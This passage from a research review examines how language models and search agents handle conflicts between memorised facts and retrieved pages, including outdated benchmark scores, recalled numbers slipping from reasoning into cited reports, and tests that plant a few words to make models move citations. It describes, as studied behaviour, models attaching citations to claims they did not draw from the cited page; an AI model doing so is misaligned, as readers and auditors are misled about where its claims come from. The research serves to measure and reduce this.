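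Llama-2 switched to the passage's answer in 61% of cases for changing facts and 78% for static ones, and the other two models showed similar gaps. The number of edits was also a better predictor than popularity, although both correlations were weak. Marjanović and colleagues concluded that retrieval will work least well for the facts that change most often. But old memory explains only part of the gap. Llama-2 kept its earlier answer despite the passage in 9.4% of cases for changing facts and 6.2% for static ones, and many of its other failures were new wrong answers.

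A second 2024 benchmark, MuLan, led to the opposite conclusion, that changing facts are easier to update. In *Temporal Fact Conflicts in LLMs*, Dey, Ounis and colleagues (2026) reproduced both results and then applied each study's measure to the other's facts. DynamicQA's measure here is the share of cases in which the model switched to the answer given in a passage. MuLan's is the share of firmly remembered answers that the model replaced after being prompted to imagine a different fact. The table shows the results for Llama-2 Chat.

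| Source of the facts | Measure | Static facts | Changing facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DynamicQA | DynamicQA's | 72.5% | 57.7% |
| DynamicQA | MuLan's | 44.3% | 26.6% |
| MuLan | DynamicQA's | 70.4% | 79.5% |
| MuLan | MuLan's | 38.7% | 52.4% |

For this model, the result depends on which facts are tested, not on the measure. Dey and colleagues point out that 1,369 of DynamicQA's 2,495 changing facts had an edit count of only 2, and that such edits may be corrections or synonyms. A film's director doesn't change, however often people edit the entry. MuLan uses relations that have one valid answer at a time, such as who holds an office, so its facts are more like a headcount. Models were also less confident about MuLan's changing facts, and in Wu and colleagues' tests, lower confidence made a model more likely to follow a page.

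This doesn't settle the question in MuLan's favour. In the Gemma 3 family, the 4-billion-weight model replaced changing facts more often than unchanging ones (47% against 38%), but the 1-billion and 12-billion models showed almost no difference. Dey and colleagues consider it an open question whether a page reliably corrects outdated memory. Both benchmarks used other names of the same kind as replacement answers, rather than the actual successor to an old value.

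### Pages that contain several years

A newer page often repeats the old figure. Page 3 might give 9,000 employees in its first paragraph and the old figure of 12,000 in a history of the company. Kortukov and colleagues found that models keep a remembered answer more often when it also appears on the page, so outdated memory may be most likely to override a newer page when that page reports the change.

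The introduction to *Question Answering under Temporal Conflict* (Özer and Yıldız, 2025) says that models, "especially larger ones", fall back on memory when supporting and conflicting evidence appear together. This claim summarizes earlier work by Xie, Kortukov and their colleagues. Özer and Yıldız didn't test it with their own two benchmarks, which they built from texts that contain several versions of a fact.

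The first benchmark, Temporal Wiki, asks questions such as which team LeBron James played for in 2014. Three models answered without documents, then with the Wikipedia article from either soon after the year in question or the latest version. On questions they had answered correctly without documents, their accuracy fell to 80–85% with the full earlier article and 76–78% with the latest one. Some of this drop is expected, since a few of the original answers were probably lucky. But the models also did worse with the latest article on the other questions, which suggests that the right answer is harder to find when an article covers more years. The results don't show whether the wrong answers came from memory or from another year in the article.

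The evidence on model size is also mixed. Llama 3.1 70B was usually more accurate than the two smaller models when given selected passages. When given the full earlier article, however, it corrected 65% of its wrong answers, compared with 69% and 70% for the smaller models. The larger model may have relied more on memory, or its wrong answers may have been on harder questions, because it had fewer of them to begin with.

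### An old score with a new link

Reports about AI are especially prone to outdated claims. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6.1 Sol replaces GPT-6 Sol* (September 29, 2026) described how OpenAI had replaced GPT-6 Sol after a week. GPT-6 Sol had cost half as much as the model before it. A language model's training text doesn't include releases that came after it ended, so an agent can get the current name and price only from a page.

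Benchmark scores change almost as fast. FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems from the research organization Epoch AI. Its hardest part, Tier 4, originally had 50 problems, and Epoch kept 48 of them private for scoring, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*.

| Date | Leading score on Tier 4 | Model | Problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | 6.3% | o4-mini | Original set |
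| January 2026 | 31% | GPT-5.2 Pro | Original set |
| June 2026 | 88% | Claude Fable 5 | Corrected set |
| September 2026 | 97.6% | GPT-6 Astra | Corrected set |

The first score comes from Wolf (2025), *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics*. The next two come from The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro solves math problems that stumped every AI model* and *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports the last score as 97.6%, which OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* rounds to 98%.

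The first and last scores aren't strictly comparable, because Epoch AI corrected 12 Tier 4 problems and removed 7 in June 2026 (*FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, 2026). But the corrections can't explain most of the rise. o4-mini's 6.3% is 3 of the 48 private problems. Even if it had also solved all 12 corrected problems, it would have had 15 of the remaining 41, or about 37%.

Imagine that in October 2026 a user asks an agent what AI can do in mathematics, and the model behind it remembers the coverage from 2025:

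1. The agent's plan includes a line about why the best models still fail nearly all Tier 4 problems.
2. It searches for "why AI struggles with FrontierMath Tier 4". These words favour pages like Wolf's article, much as the user's wrong guess did in the searches that Xiao and Yu studied.
3. It also opens Epoch's page on the corrected set and takes notes on how the test works, but not on the scores.
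4. It writes "Even the best models solve only about 6% of Tier 4 problems" and links to Epoch's page, because that is the newer and more authoritative source.

A reader who sees a 2026 source will probably assume the 6% figure is from 2026. If the agent had linked to OpenAI's announcement instead, the 98% on that page would show the mistake.

The agent could also have copied the outdated claim from Wolf's article, which describes "current AI models" as performing poorly. That was accurate in July 2025. In the title of Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025), "today's models" means those of October 2025. An outdated claim therefore doesn't prove that the agent wrote from memory. A date in the sentence would solve the problem in both cases, because "in July 2025, the best model scored 6.3%" remains true.

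The audits by Venkit, Onweller, Zhan, Hirsch and their colleagues don't give separate error rates for outdated model names, prices or scores, so they don't show how often reports about AI contain this mistake.

### Dates in the prompt and beside each page

Developers can easily put the current date in an agent's prompt. In Hossain and colleagues' tests, a date worked much better than an instruction to be up to date, and it changed the model's preference in only 2–7% of cases without a conflict. But the researchers chose dates on which the newer person held office. Today's date may be later than anything in the model's training text, and they didn't test whether a date that late would help. The current date may be more useful during the search, where it could lead the agent to look for scores from September 2026 instead of repeating the ones it remembers.

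Publication dates beside each page would let the agent compare sources by age, but dates alone may not be enough. In Unified Clark, the second benchmark by Özer and Yıldız, the researchers gave models a series of dated news articles about one subject and told them to use only those articles to list every answer over time, such as all of a player's teams. Models that received all the articles in full answered only 39–47% of the questions correctly.

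Accuracy rose to 69–76% when the model first listed the relevant facts with their dates, then answered from the entries that matched the question. This method also removed irrelevant text, so we can't attribute the whole gain to the dates. A research agent could keep similar notes, such as "9,000 employees, March 2026, page 3". It would then have a reason to check any undated figure in its plan, such as 12,000 employees.

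However, an agent that always trusts the newest page will make the opposite error. A directory updated yesterday may still contain the 12,000 it copied two years ago. Reposts cause a similar problem. Sina's copy of *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (henry, 2026) is dated September 22 and reports that Astra solved the last unsolved Tier 4 problem "just now". The article first appeared on another site, so the date on the copy may not be the date of the news.

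A new page can also come from a source with an interest in the result. OpenAI announced a score of 99.9% for Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a test of reasoning in unfamiliar environments, but according to noze, the organization that runs the test reported 63%. Luo and colleagues found that models often accept a single believable false document, so a recent date could make a poor page even more persuasive.

When two figures conflict because they come from different times, the agent often doesn't have to choose between them. If it can date both and find a source for each, it can write that the manufacturer had 12,000 employees in 2024 and 9,000 in 2026.

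## Does reasoning before writing bring memory into the answer?

Dated notes help an agent only if it also records where each figure came from, and some figures first appear in the agent's own reasoning. Many models write a chain of thought before they answer, in which they break down the question, discuss what they have read and decide what to do next. If the model writes there, from memory, that the manufacturer has 12,000 employees, the number becomes part of the context, and the model may later use it as if it had read it on a page.

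### From a recalled number to a cited sentence

A language model writes one token at a time, and each token depends on all the text before it, including the model's own reasoning. This invented trace shows how a recalled number could reach a report:

1. Before searching, the agent reasons: "This is a large manufacturer, about 12,000 employees as I recall. I need its products and history."
2. It opens page 3, which covers the products and history but gives no headcount.
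3. It reasons again: "I now have the basics. Founded in 1962, makes industrial pumps, about 12,000 employees."
4. It writes "Founded in 1962, the company makes industrial pumps and has 12,000 employees" and links to page 3.

In the first step, the agent marks the headcount as a memory with the words "as I recall." In the third, it puts the headcount beside two facts from page 3 and drops those words. When it drafts the sentence, its summary no longer shows that the headcount came from memory.

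If page 3 had given 9,000, the agent could have noticed the conflict. But it would already have stated its own figure, and in Jeripity Venkata's conversation test, doing so made some models less willing to accept a new one.

### Reasoning helps models recall

Reasoning helps a model recall more of what it has learned. In experiments reported in *Thinking to Recall* (2026), models with reasoning turned on answered simple factual questions that were practically out of reach without it. The extra text gave the model more computation, regardless of its content, and related facts in the text led the model to the answer. For example, a model that writes down what it knows about the manufacturer's plants might then recall the headcount.

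When the related facts were false, the final answer was more likely to be false too. This is fairly direct evidence that a claim recalled during reasoning can influence what the model writes next, although the questions came without documents.

Calderon and colleagues found that, by reasoning, models trained to reason could recall 40–65% of the facts they had stored but couldn't recall directly. Reasoning helped most with facts that were hard to recall, raising Gemini-3-Pro's recall by 20.1 points for rare facts and 11.3 for popular ones. This complicates audits that compare a report with the model's closed-book answer, because a model answering with reasoning turned off may fail to produce a number that the agent recalled while reasoning.

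These gains may be smaller in a research agent. In tests described in *IRB* (2026), all the reasoning models wrote less reasoning when they had retrieved text.

### Unsupported claims in the reasoning

Nie, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps*, tested small models that reason about a supplied passage before answering a question on it. A larger model, Qwen3-32B, judged whether each sentence of the reasoning was faithful to the passage. The researchers also identified the key sentences, those most relevant to the answer. The table shows results for questions about news articles.

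| Measure | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Qwen3-1.7B |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful answers | 67.4% | 92.0% |
| Reasoning with no unfaithful sentence | 6.0% | 28.4% |
| Reasoning with no unfaithful key sentence | 39.1% | 52.9% |
| Unfaithful sentences when the answer was correct | 21.0% | 8.3% |
| Unfaithful sentences when the answer was wrong | 40.6% | 19.7% |

The 6.0% figure makes the reasoning look worse than it was, because a single unfaithful sentence fails the whole text. If each sentence had an independent 20% chance of being unfaithful, only 7% of 12-sentence texts would pass. The key sentences allow a fairer comparison, and they were still unfaithful more often than the answers.

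Many of these errors didn't reach the answer. For at least 61% of questions, the DeepSeek model's reasoning contained an unfaithful sentence and the answer was still faithful. But a short answer has room for only one or two facts, so more of the reasoning could end up in a report.

Nie and colleagues also had GPT-5.2 write new questions about the points the models had got wrong in their reasoning. The DeepSeek model gave unfaithful answers to 59.5% of them and Qwen3-1.7B to 48.8%. These rates are probably too high for typical questions, because the researchers chose from five candidate questions for each case and kept the one that caused the most errors. But a reasoning error that doesn't affect one answer can still matter when the model has to write about that exact point, as it might in a report.

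An unfaithful sentence can be a misreading, so these rates don't measure memory. Pham, Le and Luu (2026), in *GRACE*, sorted errors by type. Ten models answered questions from supplied documents, giving their reasoning step by step with citations, and human annotators labelled 2,044 steps from 437 answers. On the two question sets that required combining facts from several Wikipedia passages, 44–49% of the steps were unfaithful to the documents. The errors fell into four types:

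- a claim that none of the documents supports (46.2% of the errors)
- a contradiction of something in the documents
- a fact from the documents attached to the wrong person or thing
- a failure to notice evidence that was there

About a fifth of all steps in these two sets therefore contained a claim that no document supported. As in the audits of reports, the share containing claims from memory is at most this high, because the unsupported claims include inventions and inferences that go too far. Pham and colleagues chose answers on which automated judges had disagreed, so the rates would probably be lower in an ordinary sample.

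Of the answers with at least one unfaithful step, 49.5% were still correct. Some of those steps may have been irrelevant, but a step that used a true fact from memory would also leave the answer correct.

### Where search agents lose touch with their sources

In the GRACE experiment, the models received all the documents at once. *Beyond Correctness* (Zhou, Feng and colleagues, 2025) tested small agents that alternate between reasoning and searching. It checked whether each query followed from the preceding reasoning, whether the reasoning after a search properly used the retrieved text, and whether the answer appeared in the last stretch of reasoning. The table shows how the versions with about 7 billion weights performed on HotpotQA, a set of questions that each require several facts.

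| Agent | Correct answers | Query follows from reasoning | Reasoning fits retrieved text | Answer appears in reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | 43.3% | 81.7% | 56.4% | 77.4% |
| ReSearch | 40.6% | 80.8% | 58.6% | 91.2% |
| DeSA | 42.4% | 25.6% | 16.0% | 48.5% |

All three agents did worst at using the retrieved text. Search-R1 and ReSearch mostly searched for what their reasoning called for, and Search-R1 did so 93.5% of the time on simpler questions. DeSA's figure was 25.6%, which doesn't fit Zhou and colleagues' description of all the agents as good at this.

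Search-R1 and ReSearch usually gave answers that were already in their reasoning (last column), so a remembered fact that got into the reasoning would have a good chance of reaching the answer.

However, a low score for using the retrieved text doesn't show that the agent used memory instead, because the judge also failed reasoning that simply ignored the text. One version of Search-R1, trained with an extra reward for following the required format, scored only 23.6%. It often went straight to its next query without discussing what it had found.

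Zhou and colleagues then trained Search-R1 with an additional reward for reasoning that fits the retrieved text. Across seven question sets, the share of such reasoning rose from 60.8% to 69.7%, and correct answers rose from 43.1% to 44.7%, so staying closer to the sources didn't make the agent less accurate. Rewarding only correct answers, which may also affect how models cite, had less consistent results. It made the reasoning less faithful in the DeepSeek model that Nie and colleagues tested and in two of the three models that Pham and colleagues trained.

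### Reasoning models don't all behave alike

Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?*, compared reasoning models with versions that don't reason by asking them questions without giving them documents. They found that the effect of reasoning on factual accuracy depended on how developers had trained the model, so reasoning may not always lead a model to write more unsupported claims.

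Models trained first on worked examples of reasoning, and then on problems with automatic rewards for correct answers, became more accurate. For example, Qwen3-32B answered 65.1% of TriviaQA questions correctly with reasoning on and 61.1% with it off. Models trained in only one of these ways usually became less accurate. MiMo-7B-RL-Zero, trained only with rewards, scored 15.5%, compared with 45.4% for the model it was built from.

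Some of the less accurate models kept repeating the same flawed line of thought. Others gave a final answer that didn't match their reasoning, so a fact in the reasoning doesn't always reach the answer. The benefit of the full training sequence is also in dispute. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) cites another study in which the practice stage often increased hallucinations, even when it followed worked examples.

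The questions came without documents, so these results show how accurate a model's memory is, not whether the model relies on it over a provided page. Better recall could make unsupported claims in a cited report harder to notice, because more of them would be true.

Reasoning might also help an agent give up a figure it has already stated. Sadhu, Shahad and Marino (2026), in *DERELAB*, gave models rules about invented things, then added facts one at a time. Some facts supported the model's current conclusion and others overturned it. The researchers measured confirmation bias as

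bias gap = accuracy when a new fact supports the model's "yes" − accuracy when it overturns that "yes"

On rules with exceptions, Qwen3-32B had a gap of 67.0 points without reasoning and 0.8 points with it. In conversations where the correct answer changed, it kept its initial answer 48.3% of the time without reasoning and 3.2% with it. The weights were the same in both conditions, so this is strong evidence, though only for one model.

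GPT-5-mini also reasons, yet its gap was 66.8 points. When a fact overturned its conclusion, it identified the fact as weakening the conclusion 95.4% of the time but gave the right new answer only 20.3% of the time. It had almost no gap on a second kind of problem, about categories and subcategories.

The names were invented, as in Xiao and Yu's searches, so the models had no conflicting facts from training. The results may not apply to a headcount that a model has already learned.

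### With reasoning on and off

In *IRB*, the reasoning models were more reliable than the others when the model's memory was right and the retrieved text was wrong. In a cited report, however, relying on memory in this way could produce a true sentence that the cited source doesn't support.

*Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) tested how four models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and Qwen3-32B, evaluate sources with reasoning on and off. Reasoning made none of them better at noticing impossible statistics, so a model that reasons about a page may still accept a figure that can't be right.

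Vectara's *Why does DeepSeek R1 hallucinate so much* lists how often models hallucinated when summarizing a text, which is the closest comparison to writing a report. The rate was 3.9% for DeepSeek-V3 and 14.3% for the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. It was 3.0% for Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and 16.1% for QwQ-32B-Preview, another reasoning model. The differences were much smaller between GPT-4o and o1 (1.5% and 2.4%) and between two versions of Gemini 2.0 Flash (1.3% and 1.8%).

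These are early reasoning models, and each pair consists of two different models, so differences in training could explain the gaps. None of these studies tests the question directly by having one model write a cited report from the same pages with reasoning on and off.

### What the reasoning text can reveal

In the invented trace, an auditor can see that the 12,000 appears before the agent has opened any page. If the number isn't in the user's request or the search results either, it must have come from the model. The auditor can also see where the agent dropped the words "as I recall". If the agent had instead written "page 3 gives 12,000", the auditor could open page 3 and find that the number isn't there.

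Now suppose the reasoning never mentions a headcount, but the report gives one of 12,000. The agent may have copied the number from a page without comment, or recalled it while drafting. *Measuring Chain of Thought Faithfulness by Unlearning Reasoning Steps* (2025) points out that a model can use knowledge internally even when its written reasoning doesn't contain it. Reasoning can also aid recall just by giving the model more computation, so it may help the model recall the headcount without mentioning it. A number's absence from the reasoning is therefore weak evidence that it came from a page.

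Even when a number appears in the reasoning, the sentence in the report may not have come from that reasoning. The model could have recalled the number once while reasoning and again while drafting. How convincing a step looks is a poor guide to whether the model used it. *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (2026) cites earlier work that found only a weak match between people's judgements of whether a step supported the answer and the model's internal reliance on that step.

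A developer with access to the full record could delete the 12,000 from the reasoning and have the agent write the report again several times. If the number then usually disappeared, the agent had probably taken it from its reasoning. If the number kept appearing and no page contained it, the model was probably recalling it from its weights.

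## Are citations attached after the claim is written?

Some research agents write the whole report first and add the links in a separate step. Others write each sentence together with its citation, so the link is more likely to show where the claim came from. But in two experiments, models that were supposed to cite as they wrote sometimes cited a page only because a few words on it matched their sentence.

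### What makes a citation faithful

Wallat and colleagues call a citation faithful if it meets three conditions:

1. The page was among the documents in the model's context.
2. The page supports the claim.
3. The page had a causal effect on the claim.

Audits that open the cited page check only the second condition, and the finished text doesn't reveal whether the third holds.

A post-rationalization, which a model attaches to a claim it produced from memory, fails the third condition and may also fail the second. In one version of their question about the capital of Germany, Wallat and colleagues add a document that only praises Berlin's nightlife. If the model answers from memory and cites that document because it contains the word "Berlin", the citation is both unfaithful and incorrect. A reader can catch the problem only when the citation is incorrect. Wallat and colleagues think a model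 that answers from memory should cite itself or give no citation.

### Which step adds the links

The simplest way to add citations is to write first and search for support afterwards. *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (2023) describes one version, in which a model answers without documents and a program then cites the best match for each statement among 100 retrieved passages. The passages can't have influenced the answer, so even the citations that support it are post-rationalizations.

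In another method, the model reads documents and writes an answer without citations, and a second step finds sources for it. Wallat and colleagues describe both methods as post-hoc and unfaithful by design, because the citations don't reflect how the model arrived at its answer. That may be too strong for some agents. In the version they describe, the second step runs a new search. If it instead chooses among pages the agent has already read, it may pick the page the number came from, and the citation would meet all three conditions. But the finished sentence looks the same whether the number came from page 3 or from memory, so the citing step can't reliably distinguish the two.

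Anthropic's research system uses a separate CitationAgent to add citations after the text is written. According to the website jc-aiwiki's summary of example prompts that Anthropic has published for a system of this kind, the lead agent must leave out all citations, and the citing agent may not change the text, even by a space. If the text differs from the original, the system rejects the result.

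This rule keeps the citing agent from garbling the report, but it also prevents corrections. If the draft gives a headcount of 12,000 employees and no page has a headcount, the citing agent can leave the sentence without a link or attach one that doesn't support it, but it can't delete the number. The prompts also tell it to cite only key facts, so a missing link doesn't necessarily mean the agent found no source.

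Symbolica, another developer, publishes prompts for a research agent that has a similar step. A citing agent loads the search results gathered for the report and adds citations to the finished text.

In Nvidia's AI-Q, which Hirsch and colleagues traced, most citations enter before the orchestrator starts writing the report. The researcher agents' notes usually have citations by then, although the plan usually doesn't. Each note numbers its sources separately, so source 2 in one note may be a different page from source 2 in another. The report can therefore cite the page a claim came from only if the orchestrator keeps track of which note each number belongs to.

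Developers can also have a model write and cite at the same time. OpenAI's *Citation Formatting*, a guide for developers, explains how to instruct a model to include citations in its response. Anthropic says its Citations feature cites claims "inferred from" the documents a developer supplies. That wording implies the documents influenced the claims, which goes further than saying the documents support them.

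A system can cite a source accurately without having used it to write the claim. *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation* (Saxena, Padia et al., 2025) compared citing while writing with citing afterwards, mostly using the same small model. It scored citations on combined precision (the share of citations that were correct) and recall (the share of expected citations that were present). On ALCE, a set of general questions, the more advanced method of citing afterwards scored 42%, and citing while writing scored 21%. On FEVER, a set of ready-made factual claims, citing while writing did better, scoring 94% compared with 75% for citing afterwards.

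The 75% is the more telling figure. The claims existed before the system looked for sources, so the pages it cited could not have influenced them, yet most of its citations were correct.

Adding citations after an answer is written doesn't always work well. *On the Capacity of Citation Generation by Large Language Models* (2024) removed the citations from models' answers and added new ones based on text similarity. This helped only models that were bad at citing, and it lowered both precision and recall for those that already cited well.

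### Moving a citation with four words

Wallat and colleagues devised a test for post-rationalization in models that write and cite together:

1. The model answers a question from several retrieved pages and cites them.
2. The researchers copy a few words from one of its claims into a page that it didn't cite for that claim. They leave the page it did cite in the context.
3. The model answers again, and the researchers check whether it now cites the altered page for the same claim.

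The copied words add no evidence. If the citation records which page the model used, it should not change as long as the answer stays the same.

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, give an example in which a model's citation moved. They asked the model who plays the Joker in the film *The Dark Knight*. It answered "Heath Ledger" and cited a passage from an article about him. They then added the words "Heath Ledger plays the" to the end of another passage, a plot summary of a Batman cartoon that had mentioned neither the actor nor the film. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon passage, although the passage about Ledger was still there.

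Wallat and colleagues ran the test on Command R+, a model with 104 billion weights that the company Cohere trained to answer from documents. They used Natural Questions and planted phrases of 2–4 tokens on average, such as "Emperor penguin". How often the model cited the altered page depended on which page they had altered:

- **A page the model had judged relevant but not cited:** 57%
- **A page it had cited for something else:** 55%
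- **A random page:** 12% (116 of 936 cases)

They took these figures only from cases where the old claim reappeared in the new answer, which happened 63–70% of the time. In the paper's examples, one phrase can also have several citations, so some of these cases may be a citation added beside the original rather than one that moved.

The 57% is the share of cases in which the model cited a page that the researchers had altered to attract a citation, although the paper's abstract describes it as the share of citations that lack faithfulness. The share of unfaithful citations in ordinary answers could be higher or lower.

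Command R+ also drafts an answer before it places citations. Cohere's prompt keeps the documents in context throughout and has the model predict which are relevant and which it should cite, then write an answer without citations, then write one with them.

### What happens without the planted words

A model might cite the altered page even without the planted words. Khan and Bhuyan therefore added a control to the test, in which they ran the same set of passages without those words and subtracted the result:

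attributable rate = P(cite | planted) − P(cite | control)

The first term is the share of cases in which the model cites the passage with the planted words, and the second is the share in which it cites the passage without them.

They used a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and gave it five passages per question. They instructed it to answer only from those passages and to end every sentence with exactly one citation, so a new citation had to replace the old one. They planted the four consecutive words from each claim that had the most letters. Because the model might rephrase the claim in its second answer, a program found the sentence that shared the most words with the original and checked that sentence's citation. The table shows the results on Natural Questions.

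| Where they planted the words | Cited with the words | Cited without them | Attributable rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A retrieved passage that the answer didn't cite | 52 of 371 | 0 of 371 | 14.0% |
| A passage from a different question | 40 of 371 | 0 of 371 | 10.8% |
| A passage cited for another sentence, counting citations anywhere in the answer | 58 of 69 | 69 of 69 | −15.9% |

The first row is zero by design. Removing the planted words restores the original prompt, and the researchers had set the model to always choose the most probable next token, so it repeats its original answer. They had picked the passage because that answer didn't cite it. The whole 14.0% is therefore due to the planted words.

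The last row shows how the test can mislead. Suppose an answer about the manufacturer cites page 2 for the founding year and page 3 for the products. A researcher copies words from the sentence about products into page 2, then looks for a citation of page 2 anywhere in the new answer. There will probably be one, because the model still needs page 2 for the founding year. The researchers chose only passages that the model already cited, so without the planted words it cited the passage in all 69 cases. With the planted words, it cited the passage in 58 of the 69, or 84%. That rate reflects how the researchers chose the passages and is not strong evidence of post-rationalization.

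When Khan and Bhuyan counted only citations on the sentence the words came from, the rate was 9 out of 69 (13.0%), with none in the control. Wallat and colleagues say they also looked for citations of the same statement, so their 55% is probably not an error of this kind, but they had no control to confirm it.

The results for relevant but uncited pages still differ widely, at 57% for Command R+ and 14.0% for Qwen. Part of the gap comes from how the researchers counted, since Khan and Bhuyan included every case. If Wallat and colleagues had done the same, their figure would have been about 36–40%, assuming no other cases counted as citing the altered page. The model, the prompt, the planted phrases and the retrieved pages also differed, and neither study shows which of these differences mattered.

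The rate also varied between question sets. For Qwen it was 9.1% and 14.8% on two other sets based on Wikipedia, but only 2.9% on one based on other web pages, which are closer to what a research agent reads. Khan and Bhuyan can't say whether the type of text or the longer answers in that set caused the difference.

They summarize the Wikipedia results as about one unfaithful citation in seven. Like the 57%, this is the share of citations that moved under the test. For 37% of the Natural Questions items, all five passages came from the same document, so some citations may have moved to another part of the same article. The planted words were also always at the end of a passage, where the model may tend to notice text.

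### A moved citation can belong to a copied claim

The test shows how the model chose its citation, but not how it came up with the claim. In the Heath Ledger example, the model may have known the answer from training. Or it may have read the answer in the passage about Ledger, written its sentence, and then cited the cartoon passage because the wording matched. The cartoon citation is unfaithful in both cases, but the claim came from memory only in the first. The table shows what the test should find for each combination.

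| | Model matches the citation by wording | Model checks which page supports the claim |
|---|---|---|
| **Claim copied from a page** | Citation may move | Citation stays |
| **Claim recalled from memory** | Citation may move | Citation stays |

The two rows are identical, so the test can't tell them apart. A citation that stays could also be a post-rationalization, if the model recalled the claim and then found a page that supports it. Neither study checked the models' closed-book answers to see which claims they could have produced from memory. To find out whether a claim came from a page, researchers need to change the fact on the page, not just add words from the claim elsewhere.

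Khan and Bhuyan also acknowledge that a moved citation could count as following instructions. The prompt told the model to answer from the passages, and after the planting, the altered passage does contain words from the claim. "Heath Ledger plays the" doesn't name a role, so it poorly supports the answer, but other planted phrases may have contained more of the claim. The researchers didn't check the cases by hand to see how often this happened.

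Evidence from inside a model also suggests that citing can be partly separate from answering. In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct each question twice, once with a sentence containing the answer, such as "Kampala is the capital of Uganda", and once with an unrelated sentence of the same form. They then copied some of the model's internal values from one run into the other and measured whether the model became more likely to open a citation bracket or to end the sentence.

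The word "Uganda" in the question is the same in both runs, but copying the internal values at that word from one run to the other was enough to switch the tendency to cite on or off. Van Dort and Heuss conclude that the model marks names that appear in both the document and the question, and relies heavily on that match to determine whether it cites. When they gave the parts of the model involved in citing a 20% boost, the model added over 90% of the citations it had missed, with almost no change in how often its answers were correct, so whether it cites can change while the answer stays the same.

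The paper also argues that the model's internal representation of the answer was not among the strongest influences on the decision to cite. This claim is less certain, because the paper describes a cluster of effects at the last word of the answer.

The unrelated sentences were about other subjects, so the model could tell the two kinds of sentence apart just by matching names. The experiment doesn't show what the model would do with a sentence about Uganda that doesn't mention its capital. Such a sentence would be more like page 3 when that page covers the manufacturer but gives no headcount. If the model relies on the company's name in that case too, it might cite page 3 for a number that isn't there. But van Dort and Heuss tested one small model answering simple questions from a single document, and they didn't trace how it produced its answers.

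### Training on correct answers

Developers train many search agents by reinforcement learning, often rewarding the model when its final answer matches an answer key. Khan and Bhuyan tested whether this training also makes citations more faithful. They compared Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with three agents that other researchers had trained from it: Search-R1, ReSearch and R-Search. The table shows the attributable rate when they planted the words in a retrieved passage that the answer didn't cite.

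| Question set | Original model | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 14.0% | 12.8% | 14.1% | 14.7% |
| QAMPARI | 9.1% | 13.4% | 7.5% | 12.2% |
| HAGRID | 14.8% | 13.8% | 13.6% | 18.6% |
| RAGTruth | 2.9% | 4.1% | 3.6% | 5.9% |

None of the agents showed a reliable improvement. The only statistically significant difference was on RAGTruth, the set based on web pages, where R-Search's rate was 3.0 points higher than the original model's. But R-Search was not significantly worse on any set when the researchers planted the words in a passage from a different question, which weakens that result.

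The study had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 7 points. That rules out a large improvement on Natural Questions. But 7 points is half the original model's rate there, so the study could have missed a smaller improvement. For Search-R1, the data are compatible with anything from a drop of 6.9 points to a rise of 4.2. On RAGTruth, the original rate was 2.9%, so an improvement of 7 points wasn't possible.

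The result makes sense because, in training, an agent that finds the right answer gets the same reward whether it cites the right page or the wrong one. R-Search also gets rewards for steps in its search, but not for its citations. In *Beyond Correctness*, Search-R1 got an extra reward for reasoning that fits the retrieved text, not for citing the page that a sentence came from.

However, Khan and Bhuyan didn't test the agents the way their developers trained them to work. To give every model the same evidence, they turned off searching and supplied the five passages. This may explain why Search-R1 declined to answer 52% of the QAMPARI questions, compared with 37% for the original model. An agent that chooses its own pages might cite them differently. The study also had no model trained on the same data without reinforcement learning, so it can't isolate the effect of the rewards.

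Khan and Bhuyan propose using the test in training. A developer would plant words from the agent's answer in an uncited passage and penalize the agent if it moved its citation there. This might teach the agent to stop choosing citations by wording alone. But the agent could still write 12,000 from memory without a penalty if it then cited a page that contains the number.

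## What happens inside the model when memory and page compete?

Most of the evidence so far compares what goes into a model with what comes out. When researchers have a model's weights, they can also measure and change the steps in between, as van Dort and Heuss did for citations. Using these methods on small models, researchers have found components that push the answer towards the page and others that push it towards memory. But the same component can do either, depending on the prompt, so switching one off isn't a reliable way to make a model answer from the page.

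### From the page to the next token

A language model keeps a long list of numbers, called a hidden state, for each token in its input. The tokens pass through a stack of layers, and each layer adds something to every hidden state. Two kinds of component do this:

- **Attention heads** take information from earlier tokens and add it to the current one. A head might carry "9,000" from page 3 to the point where the model is about to write a headcount.
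- **Feed-forward layers** work on one token at a time. Earlier research links them to stored facts, so they might add what the model learned in training to the manufacturer's name.

After the last layer, the model turns the final hidden state into a score, called a logit, for every possible next token. A higher logit means a more probable token. If we treat each headcount as a single token, 9,000 and 12,000 can both have high logits, and what the model's components add to the hidden state determines which is higher.

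### Context heads and memory heads

In *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023) told models that the capital of Poland is London, then asked for the capital of Poland. They calculated how much each attention head raised the logit of "London" compared with "Warsaw". In Pythia-1.4b, an open model with 384 heads, one head stood out for favouring remembered capitals over those given in the prompt.

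They multiplied that head's output by −0.7 and ran 62,992 combinations of countries and false capitals. The share of answers with the false capital rose from 26% to 86.2%, and the share with the remembered capital fell from 43% to 4%. Because the multiplier is negative, the head pushed against the remembered capital rather than just being switched off. The result shows that one head can control the answer, but not that this head normally decides it. Amplifying the head raised the share of remembered capitals only to 50%.

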